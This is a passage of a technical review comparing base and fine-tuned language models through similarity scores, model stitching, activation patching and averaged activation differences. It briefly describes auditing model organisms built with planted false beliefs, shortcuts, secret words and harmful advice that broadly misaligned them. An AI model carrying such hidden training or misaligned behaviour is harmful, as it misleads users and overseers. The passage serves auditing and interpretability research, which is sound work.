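Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can fall sharply without any change in what a network can do. They copied the activations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at the last layer before a network's output. In the copy, they moved the activations of some images away from the rest, in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and the copy soon fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier still classified both sets with over 90% accuracy.

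Moving one image far enough had the same effect. When one row of Y is very large, L contains little except how that input differs from the others, and K contains almost nothing about that difference. Davari and colleagues proved a general formula for the limit. For one moved input of typical length, it reduces to √D/n, where D is the effective number of directions along which the activations vary. With n = 10,000 inputs and D = 100, the score falls to 0.001 even though the other 9,999 inputs have not moved.

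They then trained a network to produce CKA scores of their choosing by adding the desired pattern to the training objective. They made its layer-by-layer CKA map look like a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, among other things. Accuracy, originally 85.9%, never fell below 85.3% for these maps. They also raised the similarity between all layers with almost no loss of accuracy, and found that the network had done this partly by moving the activations for a group of images from one class far away from all the others.

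Few developers would train a model this way, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes they describe may not arise in many applications. But outliers also occur naturally, and they can raise the score as well as lower it. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs. Language models have a similar problem because a few of their activation coordinates have enormous values. CKA depends on the square of the variance along each direction, so a direction with ten times the standard deviation counts 10,000 times as much. Suppose a base model has one such direction and one ordinary direction. If fine-tuning replaces only the information along the ordinary direction with unrelated information, CKA is still 0.9999.

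Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured this weakness in BERT, an early language model from Google. They deleted the directions along which its last layer varied least, then the next least, and so on. After each step, they checked whether the damaged activations scored as further from the original than those of another BERT trained from a different random seed. They compared CKA with two alternatives:

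- **Orthogonal Procrustes** finds the rotation R that brings one set of activations as close as possible to the other, and reports the distance that remains, min |B − RA|². Ding and colleagues centre both sets and scale them to the same overall size first.
- **PWCCA** (projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis) looks for pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the activations are most correlated.

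CKA detected the damage only after 97% of the directions had been removed. By then, the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes detected the damage after about 85% of the directions had been removed, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA after about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. However, PWCCA was too sensitive to the random seed. When it was used to compare two BERTs with different seeds, it gave the two versions of layer 7 a lower similarity score than it gave layer 7 and any other layer of the same BERT.

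Ding and colleagues also studied sibling models, using 100 copies of one BERT fine-tuned on the same task with different seeds. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on a set of trick sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Using activations on ordinary sentences only, the researchers tested whether copies whose activations differed more from those of the best copy also differed more from it in accuracy on the trick sentences. The rank correlations, averaged over layers, were 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. Siblings' activations on ordinary text therefore carry some information about their behaviour on other text. When the fine-tuned models came from ten different pretrained models, no score had a correlation above 0.25 on either of two other stress tests. Differences from pretraining may have obscured those from fine-tuning,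 although accuracy also varied less on those tests.

Ding and colleagues preferred Procrustes for its consistency, but CKA ranked first for language models in a broader benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024). It ranked eighth for image models and eleventh for models trained on graphs. The benchmark compares 24 similarity scores on six tests. Two check whether a score tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether it can separate groups of models trained differently, for example with random labels or with planted shortcuts that give away the answer. The last checks whether nearby layers score as more similar than distant ones.

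CKA ranked first, but its detailed results are less impressive. For BERT models trained to classify film reviews, it ordered the layers almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.96) but had essentially no correlation with differences in accuracy (−0.06). It scored 0.38 out of 1 at separating models by how much they relied on shortcuts, compared with 0.64 for scores based on nearest neighbours. An auditor would care most about the shortcut test because its models differ in what they learned to use.

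Small preprocessing choices also mattered. *ReSi* includes two versions of Procrustes that differ only in that one first scales both sets of activations to the same size. The scaled version scored 0.49 and the unscaled version 0.86 at separating BERT models trained on real labels from those trained on partly or fully random labels. Much of the information that distinguished the models was apparently in the size of the activations, which scaling removes.

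### What CKA depends on

Similarity scores can disagree about whether training changed a model without either being wrong, because they measure different things. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that linear CKA depends only on the distances between all pairs of inputs, up to a common factor. Nearest-neighbour scores depend only on which inputs are closest to which. If training stretched long distances more than short ones but kept their order, CKA could fall even though every input kept the same neighbours.

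They also found a problem with the common practice of computing CKA for every pair of layers and keeping the highest value. The maximum over many pairs is high partly by chance, and the chance level depends on the models. Among LLaMA-1 models of different sizes, correcting these maxima for chance turned an upward trend with model size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). At fixed layers, the trend in corrected CKA across language models kept its sign. There is little reason to search over layers when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned copy, since each layer of one corresponds to the same layer of the other.

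*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) improves on CKA by treating the table of similarities as a random walk between inputs. Taking several steps of the walk brings out coarser structure, and multiplying the walks of several layers gives one score for a whole network. These variants achieved the best results so far on several parts of *ReSi* and on a test of behaviour on unusual data. But they start from the same centred table as CKA, so they would also score a pure mean shift as exactly 1.

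### Scores for models that may already share coordinates

In their survey of similarity measures, Klabunde and colleagues recommend choosing a score that ignores exactly those changes that leave two sets of activations equivalent for the purpose at hand. Their example is word vectors whose coordinates have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". Rotating the vectors would destroy these meanings, so the score shouldn't ignore rotation.

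For models trained independently, ignoring rotation makes sense because their coordinates were never matched. For a base model and its copy, or for two siblings, a rotation is a change that happened during fine-tuning. It would make probes and steering vectors from one model work less well in the other, and it would contaminate the activation difference. These pairs therefore call for a plain comparison of h_A(x) and h_B(x), coordinate by coordinate. Here is how four scores respond when the three base activations from the recipe example change in different ways:

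| Change | CKA | Procrustes | Average cosine | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add (2, 1) to every text | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Double every activation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tune on recipes | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

The Procrustes distance follows the method of Ding and colleagues and ranges from 0 (identical) to 2. Relative distance is the typical length of the activation difference divided by the typical length of a base activation.

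Only relative distance responds clearly to all four changes. Cosine similarity detects the rotation but barely changes for the mean shift, because the added vector happens to point in roughly the same direction as the activations. The same can happen in real models whose activations share a large common component. Cosine similarity also ignores length, which is only partly justified. RMSNorm removes the residual stream's length before each module, so doubling the vector doesn't change the module's output. But that output is then half as large relative to the residual stream it is added to.

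A reasonable default for siblings is to report the relative distance separately for the mean shift and the input-dependent part, along with the cosine to show how much of the change is in length. This recommendation is based more on the survey's rule than on tests comparing scores. Ding and colleagues didn't include a plain distance in their test on siblings, and the score that did best there, PWCCA, is insensitive to more kinds of difference than Procrustes is.

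Procrustes is still useful as a second measurement. After centring both sets of activations, we can compute the distance between them before and after the best rotation, without rescaling. If the rotation hardly reduces the distance, the difference between the models is mostly due to something other than rotated coordinates. If it removes most of the distance, as it would for the 90-degree twin, subtraction is unsafe. The rotation should be fitted on one set of texts and the distances measured on another, because with 200 texts and 4,096 coordinates a rotation can align even random vectors quite closely.

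A large improvement on fresh texts still has two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may have rotated the activations and adjusted the later layers to match, which leaves the model's behavior unchanged, or it may have rotated the activations without adjusting the later layers, which can change the behavior a great deal. The activations at one layer look the same in both cases, so distinguishing the two requires testing how the later layers use those activations.

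## Swapping activations between models

We can learn how a model's later layers use its activations by giving those layers another model's activations and looking at the output. This is called stitching. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015 to compare image networks, and people now also use versions of it to trace where a fine-tuned model improved.

### Three ways to join two models

Run a text x through model A up to layer k, convert the activation with a map T, and let model B's remaining layers finish the computation:

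output = B_>k( T( h_A(x) ) )

Here h_A(x) is A's activation at layer k, and B_>k is all of B's layers after k. A is the sender, B is the receiver, and the hybrid is the model formed by feeding A's activations into B's later layers. The stitching penalty is the hybrid's loss minus B's own loss. A penalty of zero means B's later layers do as well with A's activations as with B's.

Researchers choose T in one of three ways:

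- They train T on the task, freezing both models and adjusting T until the hybrid's loss is as low as possible.
- They fit T to B's activations, usually by least squares, so that T(h_A(x)) comes as close as possible to h_B(x). This is direct matching, and it ignores the task.
- They use no map and put A's activation into B unchanged.

The choice makes a large difference even for the two-number models. Model A has weights (2, −1), and model B is A turned by 90 degrees, with weights (1, 2). On a text where A's activation is (1, 1), B's is (−1, 1), and both models output 1. If we put A's activation into B without a map, the output is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. Direct matching finds the 90-degree turn and gives the right output on every text. Training on the task could equally well find the turn or the map that sends (a, b) to (2a − b, 0). The second map computes A's output and puts it in the coordinate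 that B multiplies by 1. The hybrid is then always right, although on this text B's last step receives (1, 0) instead of the (−1, 1) that B would have produced.

Each of these tests needs more than one text. For example, on the text where A's activation is (3, 1), the swap without a map happens to give the correct output, 5.

Only the swap without a map tests directly whether two models share coordinates. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, point out that the penalty doesn't measure any difference that the allowed maps can undo. If T can be any rotation, for example, the penalty doesn't measure rotation. They reject "direct plugging in" because it fails even for two networks that are identical except for the order of their neurons. That is a good reason to use a map when comparing independently trained networks, but reordering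 the neurons also makes subtraction invalid, so anyone who plans to subtract activations needs a test that reordered networks would fail.

### What a trained map can hide

Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of image networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, then joined each pair into a hybrid using a linear map trained on the task. At every layer they tried, the hybrid's error was within about 3 percentage points of the originals'. On ImageNet, they joined networks that had learned their features without labels to an ordinary classifier, with a penalty of at most 5 points. A network trained on 10,000 images did better when its early layers were replaced with those of a network trained on 25,000. As a control, they used an untrained network to supply the activations. The penalty was high, particularly at later layers, so the map alone couldn't explain the hybrids' low error. They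 concluded that successful networks learn similar representations.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, then joined layers that don't correspond. They trained 16 small image networks and joined all 256 ordered pairs at every combination of blocks. Activations from late in the sender worked well even when the map fed them into a much earlier part of the receiver. Either the late layers had kept far more detail than people assumed, or the maps were producing unrealistic activations that still led to the right class. To find out which, Hernandez and colleagues compared the task-trained maps with maps trained only to imitate the receiver's activations. The task-trained maps' outputs were usually further from the receiver's real activations, but not by enough to settle the question.

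In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found better evidence that task-trained maps produce unrealistic activations. They trained detectors to recognise activations that a given layer would not normally produce. The detectors could usually distinguish a task-trained map's output from real activations, often perfectly, while the hybrids remained highly accurate. Balogh and Jelasity also joined networks to themselves, where each layer ought to match itself better than any other layer. This held for every layer with direct matching, but with task-trained maps it held for only 64% of layers in convolutional networks and 24% in vision transformers. The training of each map had started from the direct-matching solution.

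Direct matching also has weaknesses. Between vision transformers trained from different seeds, the closest match was the corresponding layer only 25% of the time (chance was 8%). Least squares also gives the most weight to directions along which activations vary most, whether or not later layers use them. Even a close match may not be close enough. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) explains that a small mismatch can grow as it passes through the receiver's remaining layers.

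*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) reports the most extreme failures of task-trained maps. Smith and colleagues trained a sender to classify patches of colour and a receiver to read greyscale handwritten digits, which it did with 99.0% accuracy. They then trained a map to pair each colour with a digit class, using only the colour patches. The hybrid reached 100% accuracy at every layer, although none of the images it processed contained a digit. They also replaced the sender with noise scattered around ten random vectors, one for each class, and found a map from this noise into a digit classifier that worked just as well. A map for a ten-class task only needs to move ten clusters to places where the receiver gives ten different answers.

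A stricter version of stitching can catch some of these cases. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same activation in the sender as a real image does. A receiver that relies on other features will respond differently to the constructed image and the real one. Athanasiadis and colleagues train the map to reproduce the receiver's own outputs on the constructed images, then test the hybrid on ordinary ones.

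One of the senders had learned to classify photographs by a coloured pixel planted in each. Under ordinary stitching, its deep layers scored as very similar to those of a normal classifier. This held for every objective used to train the map, including direct matching. Under the stricter test, agreement with the normal classifier quickly fell to chance, while it fell much less for a normal network trained from another seed.

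A good map shows similarity in only one direction. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, explain why using two neighbouring layers of one network. The network computes the later layer's activations from the earlier layer's, so a map in that direction always exists, but the later layer may have discarded information needed to map back. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image models, they found that stitching often worked much better in one direction than the other. They recommend testing both directions and reporting the lower score.

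Almudévar and Ortega also prove that if two sets of activations are equally useful for a detailed task, they are equally useful for any coarser version of it. The reverse doesn't hold, so the choice of task matters. Most of the failures above come from image classifiers with few classes. Matching a language model's predictions across varied text is a much harder test than matching ten class labels, so it is unclear how badly a task-trained map would mislead someone comparing two language models.

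*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) tests swaps in both directions between models. It learns a rotation for each model, swaps only a chosen part of the rotated activations, and checks whether each model then behaves as expected given the swapped information. Ordinary stitching can exploit activation directions that have no effect on the sending model's own behaviour, and this method prevents that. Grant used it to compare small DeepSeek models fine-tuned to be toxic or nontoxic and found that it could reveal their misalignment. However, because the method learns the rotations, its success wouldn't show that two such models share coordinates.

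### Swapping without a map

Suppose we put a base model's activations into the later layers of its fine-tuned copy, without transforming them, on a wide range of texts. If this hybrid works about as well as the two original models, the copy's later layers can use activations in the base model's coordinates.

This also helps show whether fine-tuning that rotated the activations also adjusted the later layers to match, which Procrustes leaves open. If the later layers stayed the same, the hybrid behaves exactly like the base model. If they adjusted to the rotation, the hybrid goes wrong, and applying a rotation fitted on other texts repairs it. Comparing the hybrid with only one of the original models would miss this, since someone expecting the copy's behaviour may mistake the base model's behaviour for a failure.

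Swapping activations is much more sensitive to small rotations than averaging weights is. If model B is the two-number model A rotated by 20 degrees, the averaged model's outputs are only 3% too small. The hybrid's typical error is 35% of the typical output when activations are spread evenly over all directions. This is because the hybrid multiplies A's activation h_A by B's weights w_B instead of w_A, so its error is (w_B − w_A) · h_A, and w_B − w_A is 2 sin(10°) ≈ 0.35 times as long as w_A.

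A successful swap provides no evidence about directions that the receiver's later layers don't use on the chosen texts. An activation difference includes those directions, so part of it could still be meaningless. A swap near the end of the network is also a weaker test than one in the middle, because fewer layers remain that could process the activations incorrectly.

A failed swap is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning may have changed the coordinates, or the sender's activations may lack information that the receiver's later layers need. The hybrid may also process a combination of activations that neither model would produce, especially if we swap activations at only some tokens.

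*Represented but misread* (2026) reports both useful and misleading swaps. It compares a base version of OLMo 2 with its fine-tuned copy on textbook summaries, swapping activations at 12 layers. On the study's measure, the base model scored −0.12 and the copy −0.50. Giving the base model the copy's activations for the summary changed its score little at any layer, with results from −0.17 to −0.05. But giving it the copy's activations for the tokens after the summary lowered its score to −0.50 at layer 12 and −0.59 at layer 14. The opposite swap at layer 14 raised the copy's score to −0.02. Both models could evidently use the other's activations without a map, and fine-tuning had mostly changed what the model did after reading the summary.

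In another of its comparisons, however, the same kind of swap at layer 12 moved the base model's score to −0.48, while the copy scored only −0.04. The swap far overshot the behaviour it was supposed to reproduce, so a large effect can come from mixing the two models.

One way to control for this is to swap in activations for the same input and use the result as a baseline. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) does this with sums, where a column that adds up to more than nine carries a one to the next. The experiment runs one version of a model on a problem with the opposite carry, puts the activations into another version, and measures how far the answer moves towards the digit that the opposite carry would give. It then subtracts the movement caused by swapping in the first version's activations for the original problem. Both swaps are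 between models, so the remaining effect should reflect the carry. The test was exploratory, with only 15 pairs of problems, but it found no sign that training had changed how the model encodes carries.

As a language model reads a text, its attention heads store a key and a value for every token. Engineers have a practical reason to try reusing this cache in another model without a map, because it would save that model from reading the text again. *DroidSpeak* (2024) tested this between fine-tuned variants of language models. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, most pairs lost more than half of their accuracy when the receiver reused the whole cache. Replacing one layer's cache at a time showed that only a few layers were sensitive. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) tested five pairs of sibling models and found that reuse corrected some answers and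 spoiled others, which an average accuracy can hide. The size of the loss also depends on the model, and *KVShareArena* (2026) reports that it differs even between two models with 8 billion parameters.

These losses are a reason not to assume that sibling models are interchangeable, but they are weak evidence against subtracting residual streams. A head's keys can change coordinates while the residual stream stays the same. Replacing the whole cache also makes the receiving model combine its own queries with another model's keys and values at every layer, whereas swapping the residual stream at all tokens switches from one model to the other only once.

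### How fine-tuning on arithmetic improved entity tracking

Researchers can also use swaps to find out where a fine-tuned model's new behaviour comes from. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps hidden states one layer at a time between a base model and a copy tuned on human preferences, and treats the change in output as that layer's contribution. But a layer's hidden states include what all the earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, so if swapping them at layer 20 changes the output, the cause may be a change that fine-tuning made at layer 5.

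Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, swapped smaller pieces. They studied entity tracking, the ability to remember which property belongs to which thing. The model reads a list of the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and must complete "Box F contains the". Llama-7B gave the right object 66% of the time, while guessing would give 14%. Two copies fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data, Goat-7B with LoRA and FLoat-7B with full fine-tuning, reached 82%. Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on conversations, scored 67%.

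They began by finding the attention heads responsible in Llama-7B. They ran the model on a task and on a scrambled version of it, copied activations from the scrambled run along one path at a time, and kept the heads whose disruption hurt the correct answer most. After pruning, 72 heads remained, in four groups:

1. Structure readers appear to collect information about a box's part of the text.
2. Position detectors work out where in the list the right object is.
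3. Position transmitters carry that position to the last token.
4. Value fetchers use the position to look up the object and write it into the output.

To check that these 72 heads were enough, Prakash and colleagues replaced every other head's output with its average. Llama-7B scored 66%. With the same 72 heads intact, Goat-7B scored 73% and FLoat-7B scored 72%, nearly 90% of each copy's full accuracy. Keeping random sets of 72 heads instead gave scores of about zero. A new search in each of the two arithmetic copies found larger circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original one. The groups of heads in these circuits had the same functions as in the original circuit.

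Prakash and colleagues then used cross-model activation patching. They gave Llama-7B and a copy fine-tuned on arithmetic the same list of boxes, and replaced the outputs of one group of heads in Llama-7B with the outputs of the same heads in the copy, without transforming them. Llama-7B matched the copy's accuracy when it received the outputs of the value-fetcher heads, and its accuracy also rose substantially with those of the position-transmitter heads. Prakash and colleagues remark that the fine-tuned copies could have encoded this information in entirely different directions or at different scales, yet the base model could use it.

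The value fetchers gave the largest gain, but the position transmitters give better evidence of shared coordinates. The value fetchers write the answer almost directly into the model's output, so copying their outputs from a model that is right more often should raise accuracy as long as both models use the same coordinates in their final step. The position transmitters only pass on a location, so for their outputs to help, Llama-7B's own value fetchers had to read that location from another model's vectors and look up the right object.

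The result doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the value fetchers themselves, because their outputs in Goat-7B depend on everything the model computed beforehand, including better information about positions. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the general point that swapping activations shows where information starts to affect behaviour, but finding which weights produced it requires swapping weights. Todd and colleagues' result on month sums has the same limitation, because earlier layers may have produced the change along the 16 directions they copied at layer 18.

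Prakash and colleagues studied one task and three fine-tuned copies of one model. They patched only the groups of heads they had already linked to the task, so the experiment shows that these parts of the activations are compatible but does not test the rest.

### Unrelated language models

If two models don't share a base model, swapping activations between them usually has little or no effect without a map from one model's activations to the other's. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) describes an attempt to join two BERT models with different random seeds, using a map computed from their word embeddings without training. On film reviews, only 3 of 11 runs did clearly better than the 50% expected by chance, reaching about 70%.

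Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tested trained maps between four models from different developers: Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5-base. The study first measured how similar the models' activations were. At middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, two similarity scores were, oddly, higher for untrained versions with random weights than for the trained models. CKA was 0.81 to 0.82 for the untrained versions and 0.013 to 0.015 for the trained models, and a Procrustes score was 0.95 compared with 0.11 to 0.12. Only a score based on nearest neighbours was higher for the trained models, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with 0.05 to 0.06.

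Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few enormous coordinates in the trained models. CKA's upward bias with few inputs probably contributes too. The comparison used 24 pairs of concepts, so at most 48 inputs. With so few inputs, pure noise would score above 0.9, and untrained networks produce something close to noise. The bias affects trained models much less.

Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to convert one model's middle-layer activation for a question into a second model's, then compared the result with 20 candidates, including the second model's own activation for the same question. That activation was the closest match in 45% to 50% of cases for the three pairs among Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral, compared with 5% by chance. Conversion from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 did no better than chance.

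In the last experiment, the receiver was given only the prompt "Answer:", with the activation at its last token replaced by the converted one, and generated up to 25 tokens. A run counted as a success if the receiver's activations for the generated text were closest to those for the original question. A control used the converted activation of a different question.

| Sender and receiver | Right question's activation | Wrong question's activation |
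|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 0.0% | 3.3% |

The two pairs with Mistral as receiver showed no effect, although the maps did just as well at finding the right activation. The only positive result was 7 successes in 30 runs, which was barely significant after correcting for the three pairs tested (p = 0.047). This p-value may overstate the evidence, because the 30 runs used ten questions three times each, so the seven successes could come from as few as three questions.

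In the successful runs, Phi-3 usually wrote something related to the question without answering it. After receiving the activation for "What is the square of 9?", it wrote about the area of a triangle. For a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle, it wrote about how many legs animals have.

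## Subtracting activations and reading the average difference

A fine-tuned model often stays close enough to its base model's coordinates for subtracting their activations to make sense, but this gives thousands of numbers for every token of every text. The simplest way to reduce them is to average the differences over many texts, which leaves the mean shift that CKA discards. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025, revised 2026) introduced a method based on this average, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). ADL often gave a language model enough information to work out what another model had been fine-tuned on, without access to the training data.

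### From two models to five vectors

The method starts with 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Both models process the first five tokens of each text. At the middle layer, we subtract the base model's activation from the copy's, and average separately at each of the five positions:

m_j = average over texts x of [h_B,j(x) − h_A,j(x)], for j = 1, …, 5.

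Averaging removes nearly everything specific to individual texts. If the input-dependent part of the difference has a typical length of s, averaging over n unrelated texts shrinks it to about s/√n. With 10,000 texts this is s/100, so even a mean shift of length s/10 is ten times as long as what remains.

The first five tokens contain little of the text, and a transformer's activation at one token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so little context influences these activations. Some models put the same special marker at the start of every text, and at that position the activation difference is identical for all texts.

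Minder and colleagues also tried positions up to the 128th. The most informative position varied with the model and the fine-tuning data, but later positions were generally less informative. Deeper layers gave more relevant words, but the middle layer worked best for steering.

### Turning a vector into words

The logit lens is the quickest way to interpret such a vector. A language model normally predicts the next token by normalising its last activation and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same to a vector v from an earlier layer:

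scores = W_U · norm(v).

The recipe example had a mean shift of (2, 1). Suppose the vocabulary has three words, with weights (1, 3) for "cake", (2, −1) for "car" and (−1, 1) for "train". Before normalisation, their scores are 5, 3 and −1, so "cake" comes first. Normalisation divides all three scores by the same number, so the order doesn't change.

The logit lens reads a middle layer with the output's weights, skipping every layer in between. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* explains that a middle layer can store a concept along any direction the next layers can use, and those layers may then rotate and mix it before it reaches the output. The logit lens therefore assumes shared coordinates again, this time between two layers of one model. This assumption holds near the end of the network but can fail badly earlier on, and for some models the logit lens doesn't work at all.

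*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's own later layers to convert a vector into words. In the version that ADL uses, the prompt repeats words, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?", with each item on its own line. One replaces the activation at the question mark with the vector of interest and runs the remaining layers. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to output a word for whatever the vector represents. In four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, this technique predicted a model's next token from its activations at layer 10 onwards better than the logit lens did.

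Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the later layers can add information of their own. If the model outputs "cake", it can get from the vector to that word, but the vector may not contain everything the word suggests.

Using Patchscope on an activation difference takes extra work, because a difference is not an activation that the model would produce. Minder and colleagues rescale the difference to the length of a typical activation and try 30 multiples of that length, from 0.5 to 200. A language model picks the multiple that gives the most coherent set of words. They also use three prompts and keep only the words that rank fairly high on all three, since words from the prompt otherwise turn up in the results.

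Choosing the most coherent list could make noise look meaningful, so the result needs a baseline. For comparison, Minder and colleagues also decoded the average activations of the base model and the fine-tuned copy separately. A grader model that was given the training objective counted how many of the top 20 words were relevant. At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the words from the mean shift were relevant, many more than for either baseline. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the relevant words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The counts varied with the grader model used, but the mean shift did better than the baselines with all of them.

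The comparison with the copy's own average is also evidence that the two models' coordinates are related. Patchscope runs in the fine-tuned copy, so if the coordinates were unrelated, the base model's average would have no particular meaning there, and subtracting it should not make the copy's average easier to decode. The difference was much easier to decode, so the subtraction must have removed something that both models represent in the same way.

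In the last step, steering, Minder and colleagues add a multiple of the mean shift to every token while the fine-tuned copy answers 20 everyday requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They use the largest multiple that keeps the answers coherent. The copy trained on financial advice responded to the joke request with "Triple the risk to make returns?" In general, steered answers were much more similar to the fine-tuning data than unsteered ones were.

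All three techniques ignore the length of the mean shift. The logit lens normalises it, and the other two rescale it. A mean shift of (0.02, 0.01) therefore gives the same words as one of (2, 1). This helps us detect weak traces, but it also means that a clear list of words is not evidence of a large change. We need to measure the length before rescaling to know how large the change is.

### What an agent could work out

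To find out whether these results are useful, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the fine-tuning objective. They tested it on 33 model organisms made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

- Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that professional bakers use frozen butter and bake cakes at 450°F. There were five sets of facts, each taught to four models.
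- Six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, which also made them behave badly on other subjects.
- Six played a guessing game in which they gave hints about a secret word.
- One had acquired a love of cats from lists of numbers, as in the experiments on subliminal learning.

The agent received the top 20 words from both decoding techniques at all five positions, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each of the 20 requests. It could then send up to five prompts, each to both the base model and the copy. The comparison agents received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests and no activation data, but could send up to 50 prompts.

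A grader with access to the true objective marked each description from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 meant that nothing in it was correct, and the other grades depended on the type of organism:

| Organism | Needed for a 2 | Needed for a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | Roughly the right topic | Over 75% of the key facts in general terms, and at least 25% exactly |
| Harmful advice | Roughly the right topic, or that the model gives advice in a peculiar way | The topic, and that the training was unsafe and may have misaligned the model |
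| Secret word | A guess in the general area of the word | The guessing game and the word itself |
| Love of cats | Anything about animals | That the model was trained to love a specific animal |

Minder and colleagues ran each agent five times on each organism and averaged the grades:

| Agent | Organisms with at least a 2 | Organisms with at least a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation data, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
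| Activation data, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| No activation data, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

This is a big advantage for the activation data, and the second row shows that little of it came from talking to the models. But a grade of 2 is easy to earn. If a model had learned false facts about why productivity rose at Mercedes, the answer "business strategy" would be enough for a 2. The 91% therefore means that the agent nearly always found the subject of the training data. It found most of the details much less often.

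The paper's abstract also describes the agent as over 30 times better at identifying specific details, which seems to come from dividing 30% by 1%. One organism out of 33 would be 3%, so the 1% can't represent a whole number of organisms. Dividing by such a small percentage also makes the ratio very sensitive to small changes, so the difference between 91% and 39% is a better guide.

The advantage doesn't depend on GPT-5, since an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well. In a single run with a version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering, the agent with activation data scored at least 2 on 97% of organisms, while the one without it did so on 12%, even with 50 prompts. The activation data apparently makes the task easy enough for a weaker agent.

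The agents without activation data did well on the guessing-game organisms because these models revealed the game when asked. Activation differences help most when a change is hard to discover by talking to the model.

The 33 organisms started from models that had already been trained for chat. As a harder test, Minder and colleagues took the false-fact organisms in two models and subtracted the activations of the version from before chat training instead. The difference then covered both the chat training and the later fine-tuning, but the agent's grades hardly changed. A short, narrow fine-tune evidently showed up more clearly in these averages than all of chat training did.

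### Replacing one direction

The words and the steered answers show that the mean shift is related to the training data, but not that the fine-tuned copy uses it. To test this, Minder and colleagues ran both models on the same text and replaced the copy's activation along the mean shift with the base model's. With m as the mean shift, the new activation is

h_new = P h_A + (I − P) h_B, where P = m mᵀ / |m|².

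The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along m. Since h_B = h_A + d, the formula simplifies to

h_new = h_B − P d,

so the intervention undoes whatever part of the activation difference lies along m and leaves the rest alone.

On the fine-tuning documents, this raised the loss in all three models tested (Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 3 1B and a Llama 3.2 model), averaged over three sets of false facts. On ordinary web text, it lowered the loss in Qwen and Llama. The shift along this direction had helped these two fine-tuned models predict their training data but made them worse at predicting ordinary web text, which is what we would expect from overfitting. Minder and colleagues suggest that if every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time, because nothing in the training data penalises it for doing so on other subjects. This fits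 Wang and colleagues' finding that LoRA fine-tuning often amounts to adding a constant vector. But full fine-tuning left slightly stronger traces, so the effect isn't specific to LoRA.

As a control, Minder and colleagues made the same replacement along 64 other directions, each the difference between the base model's activations at two random tokens of chat data. They chose these over purely random directions because those may have no effect on the later layers. The effects were close to zero for Qwen and Llama.

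For Gemma 3, replacing the mean shift slightly raised the loss on ordinary text, about as much as the control replacements did. Minder and colleagues attribute this to a large difference between Gemma's representations before and after fine-tuning. If so, the later layers of the fine-tuned copy work poorly when any part of the base model's activation is mixed in, and that damage hides any benefit from removing the overfitting. The result for the fine-tuning documents still holds, because replacing the mean shift had a much larger effect there than the controls did.

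The Gemma result is a reason for caution in any comparison of this kind. The control replacements insert small parts of the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model without a map between the two, so they also test whether the fine-tuned model can use the base model's activations. If replacements in directions unrelated to the fine-tuning do harm, the two models may no longer use the same coordinates.

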